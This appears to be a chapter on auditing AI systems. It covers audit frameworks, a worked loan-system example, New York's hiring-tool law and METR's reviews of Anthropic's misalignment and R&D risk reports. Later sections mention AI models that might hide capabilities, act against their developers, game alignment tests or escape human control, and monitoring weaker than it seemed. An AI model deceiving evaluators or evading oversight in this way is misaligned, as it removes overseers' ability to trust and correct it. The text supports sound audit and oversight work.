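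If no affordable change works, the lender has to reduce what the system may do or replace the review with another control. Keeping a review that does not work can create what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility but not the ability to prevent harm. Hsu and colleagues note that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable. The reviewers caught only four in 15 of the self-employed incomes, so the lender could rely on its automatic comparison with tax returns for those instead.

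## Auditing the whole process

While seeded errors test one review point, an audit covers all the controls together, and the auditor must be someone who doesn't run them. The lender's auditor begins by setting the scope, such as every change to the loan system in the past year. She then chooses the criteria, which might include the lender's own procedures, the EU AI Act and a limit on the gap in error rates between groups. She collects evidence, tests it against the criteria and writes up her findings. Managers agree on a remedy for each finding, and some months later she checks whether the remedies worked. An ISO/IEC 42001 certification audit follows much the same steps, with the organisation's management arrangements as the criteria.

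### The internal audit framework of 2020

Accountants and engineers audited whole processes long before anyone audited AI. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Raji, Smart and colleagues, adapts their methods for a company that audits its own product before launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The paper divides the audit into five stages and follows two invented products through them, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

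In the scoping stage, the auditors ask what the product is for, whom it could harm and what has happened with similar products elsewhere. They barely examine the system itself. The photo booth can at worst exclude or annoy some customers, but a mistake by the screening tool could leave a child in danger or break up a family. The reviewers should come from varied backgrounds, because developers often cannot see their own assumptions.

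In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built each part, how the parts fit together and who could act on the findings. They also interview the engineers and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a list of the ways each part could fail and what would follow. The interviews are important because decisions that each look sensible can still do harm together. The lender's engineer thought the latest month's income was more current, and the head of credit risk saw an overall result that met the rule. An auditor who talked to both might have asked what happens to people whose monthly income varies.

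Artifact collection means gathering the documents that the team should already have produced, such as model cards and descriptions of the data. For the photo booth, these show that the training pictures are fairly balanced by gender but that 78 per cent are of people aged 45 or younger. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the team write it. This helps the next auditor, but a document written during the audit is poor evidence of what the team knew when it made its decisions.

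In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed. They might test the child-abuse tool with pairs of profiles that differ only in a characteristic linked to a vulnerable group. The lender's auditor could take 100 old applications and spread the same annual income unevenly over the year. The recommendations would stay the same under the old income rule, but many would change under the new one, so she would have found the problem before the carpenter did.

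In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles, then write a plan with the engineers to reduce the remaining risks. The company might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and launch it, but delay or cancel the screening tool. The auditors keep all the documents in a design history file, as makers of medical devices do, and base their final report on it.

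The framework leaves some difficult choices to its users. Raji and colleagues ask how close two groups' error rates must be, but do not answer. They also do not say which systems a company should audit. They acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and warn that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. The audit also ends before launch, so it would not have covered the lender's later change to the income rule unless the lender treated that change as a new product.

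### Auditing at any stage

Benbouzid and colleagues wanted a procedure that outside auditors could also use, at any stage of the lifecycle. They doubted that auditing a system against principles the company chose itself can establish whether the system is ethical. Their method adapts the auditing of ordinary information systems, and they tried it on real systems at two organisations.

To plan the work, the auditor goes through each step of the lifecycle and asks about its risks, using questions from a European Commission checklist. A team can reuse the answers on other projects that share the same steps. During the fieldwork, the auditor collects two kinds of evidence. The first is information that the developers disclose, such as the lender's test report, which the auditor has to trust is correct. The second comes from experiments the auditor runs with direct access to the data or the model,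 such as rerunning the lender's test.

The tests also come in two kinds. Compliance tests check whether the developers built what they specified. The lender would have passed these because it met its own rule, so the auditor can also devise custom tests for things the developers did not think of, though this makes audits harder to compare. Benbouzid and colleagues also mention a suggestion that developers write a structured argument for why their system is good enough, so that the auditor can challenge its assumptions and evidence one at a time. Outside evaluators of the most advanced AI models now do much of their work this way.

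The final report also gives the timing of the next audit, which may follow a fixed schedule or a particular event, such as the use of the system in a new setting.

### Tracing the lender's releases

Suppose the auditor gets a list of the lender's 52 releases over the past year from the servers. She has found that 47 had an approval in the audit trail before they went live, and has looked into the other five. Now she wants to know whether the 47 approvals were based on evidence.

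Checking one release properly takes the auditor about three hours, so she chooses 15 of the 47 releases. She takes all five that changed the cut-off or the way the system reads an applicant's data, because these can do the most harm, and draws ten of the other 42 at random. A random sample alone would be risky. If three of those 42 had a serious fault, ten random picks would have a 43 per cent chance of missing all three.

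She asks the same four questions about each release. The results are invented.

| Question | Five high-risk changes | Ten random releases |
|---|---|---|
| Did the test finish before the approval? | 5 | 10 |
| Was the tested version the one that went live? | 3 | 9 |
| Did the results cover each group and meet the criteria? | 2 | 8 |
| Did the approver open the results first? | 3 | 7 |
| All four | 1 | 6 |

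After confirming that nobody has altered the trail, the auditor answers the first question from its timestamps. She answers the second by comparing the digital fingerprint of the tested files with that of the files on the server. If an engineer makes even a harmless correction between the test and the release, nobody has tested the released version.

The fourth question is only a minimum, because someone can open a file without reading it. The auditor also asks the head of credit risk, for a few of the releases, what result would have made her refuse approval. If she cannot name one, the approval was probably a formality. The auditor can also repeat a test with applications she chooses herself and see whether the result holds.

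Four of the ten randomly chosen releases fell short in some way. This is compatible with anywhere from 7 to 29 failures among all 42 releases, so the auditor should report what went wrong in each case and not put much weight on the failure rate.

She then works forward from approvals to later events. Some approvals and waivers carry conditions, such as a deadline for a postponed test. An auditor who starts only from releases can miss a forgotten condition, because a test that was never run leaves no record.

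A useful finding includes the rule, what happened instead, why it happened and what harm it could do. In this case, the lender's rules require results for each group, but three of the five high-risk releases lacked satisfactory ones. The cause might be that the test software prints group results only when an engineer asks for them. As a remedy, the head of engineering has 30 days to make the software print them every time. A memo reminding engineers to ask would be quicker, but its effect would probably not last.

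Three months later, the auditor examines the high-risk releases made since the repair. She does not accept a new written policy as proof. If managers say they have dealt with ten findings but she can confirm only seven, she reports the other three to the board as open.

### Who audits, and who pays

The lender could use its own staff for this work, hire a firm or wait for a public authority to do it.

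| Auditor | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Usually all records and staff, including unfinished work | Weak, since the organisation pays and promotes its members | Salaries, but little time spent learning the system |
| Contracted firm | Whatever the contract allows | Better, but the client usually chooses and pays the firm | Fees, and staff time to explain the system |
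| Public authority | Whatever the law allows, even if the organisation objects | Strongest, though it may lack staff or political support | Public money or a levy on the industry |

The main advantage of internal auditors is access. According to Raji and colleagues, outsiders can often test only a model's outputs, because companies protect training data and earlier versions of the model as trade secrets. Benbouzid and colleagues say that third-party audits cost more but earn more trust, especially if they lead to a recognised certificate. The lender's internal auditor could start reviewing the 15 releases tomorrow. But if she and the head of credit risk report to the same executive, she might hesitate to write that the head approved changes without reading the results, so she should report to the board.

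The best evidence on auditor independence comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the state regulator and changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories. Each of these factories was randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

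Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

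The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are hired and that companies respond to honest audits. It does not show which part of the change caused these effects, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements were introduced together. Nobody can remeasure a loan model's fairness within days, as an engineer can with a chimney, so the method is most relevant to facts that a second auditor can check. A regulator could assign the lender's auditor from a pool, pay her from a levy on all lenders and have someone else re-examine three of her 15 releases.

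### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law does not set a pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

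*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment. Each employer decides whether its own tool does so, and some may not have used such tools at all. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was not covered by it.

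The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, although rejected candidates can hardly know that an audit is missing. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

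Together with the evidence from Gujarat, this suggests that requiring audits achieves little unless somebody checks which organizations the requirement covers and whether the audits took place. The city could have required every large employer to state publicly whether it used such a tool and to name a manager responsible for the statement, since a false statement is much easier to prosecute than a failure to disclose.

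### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside audits of the leading AI developers have so far depended on the developers' consent. The most detailed example is the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, on Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument there consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a list of ways the company might be wrong. An evaluator can therefore challenge the argument claim by claim.

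METR (2026) had reviewed part of the previous report in May. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. The company had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The sample was small, the possible answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because there were no public reports of anyone automating a key field with it, so a certificate showing only a "pass" would have hidden the weakness of Anthropic's evidence.

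*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

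By then METR had much better access to study a different question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

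METR's access still had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR, although it received a great deal of information, neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models itself. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

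In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

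The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerned what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration, although Anthropic had not declared this.

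Part of the disagreement was about wording. Anthropic's public report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The numerical difference is tiny, but someone who reads "not yet" will assume there is time left. Only an auditor with both versions could have seen how uncertain the company was.

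Five days after METR's publications, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests that the review may have had some influence, but the company was also gathering new evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how much.

### What readers could not check

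Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The published assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

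Readers can examine the evidence from test scores. Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into one index, and METR estimated that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. On this evidence alone, a sceptic could argue that little had changed. METR's judgment also rested on the redacted material, so readers who doubt that judgment cannot check whether it is right.

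The redactions matter even more for forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as finding no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but notes that Anthropic removed the supporting analysis. Outsiders therefore cannot check what may be the most important finding for anyone planning regulation.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that any redactions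 important to its conclusions were noted in the report. But the pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against them, a subject that probably reveals less about how to build a better model.

### Should outside audits be compulsory?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR. Evaluators must have the necessary expertise and hold no shares in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six evaluators are working at Anthropic and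 that the company cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can still require some redactions.

This arrangement is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could decline to join. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would change that. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, so its evaluators would have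 less to measure a company against. None had become law by early December 2026.

Many researchers support the general idea without endorsing a particular law. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to a statement of research priorities that includes secure access for independent third parties (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so developers need stronger incentives to use them.

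Cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. METR's study took about 28 person-weeks, not counting Anthropic staff time, and that is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. Finding qualified people is harder than finding the money. If a law required the same work at ten companies four times a year, it would take more than 20 full-time evaluators for that one question. The expense would be a much greater burden for a small lender, so a law could reasonably let it use an internal auditor, with occasional checks by a regulator.

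The objection about capture is more serious. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR acknowledges that its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. The paper argues that METR's staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials whom regulators place inside banks, but those officials have legal powers.

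METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which shows that it does not simply repeat the company's views. But METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it is under pressure even if it has resisted so far. As in the Gujarat experiment, the audited company does not pay the auditor, but here the company still chooses the auditor. Nobody with access to the redacted evidence repeats METR's analysis. A law could fix both problems by having a public body assign the evaluators and recheck a sample of their work.

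The need for secrecy can justify keeping some evidence from the public, but not from a regulator. Anthropic says that some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A law could require developers to give an unredacted copy of the report to a public authority that can protect it, and let evaluators publicly describe every important omission, as METR did. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A subpoena would work once, but a standing duty would also cover companies that never invited an auditor.

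The objection that audits may give false assurance is harder to answer. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, supports outside evaluation in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* but warns that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" has run ahead of the science. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. If evaluators also have to keep their evidence secret, other researchers cannot find mistakes in their methods, and the standards that a proper audit needs will take longer to develop.

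An outside auditor can already establish facts such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether its public report matches the private one, and whether anyone had the power to stop a release. The law could require these checks now. When evaluators judge the larger question of whether a model is safe, the law could require them to publish their reasoning and how confident they are, and forbid developers to advertise the result as a certificate of safety.
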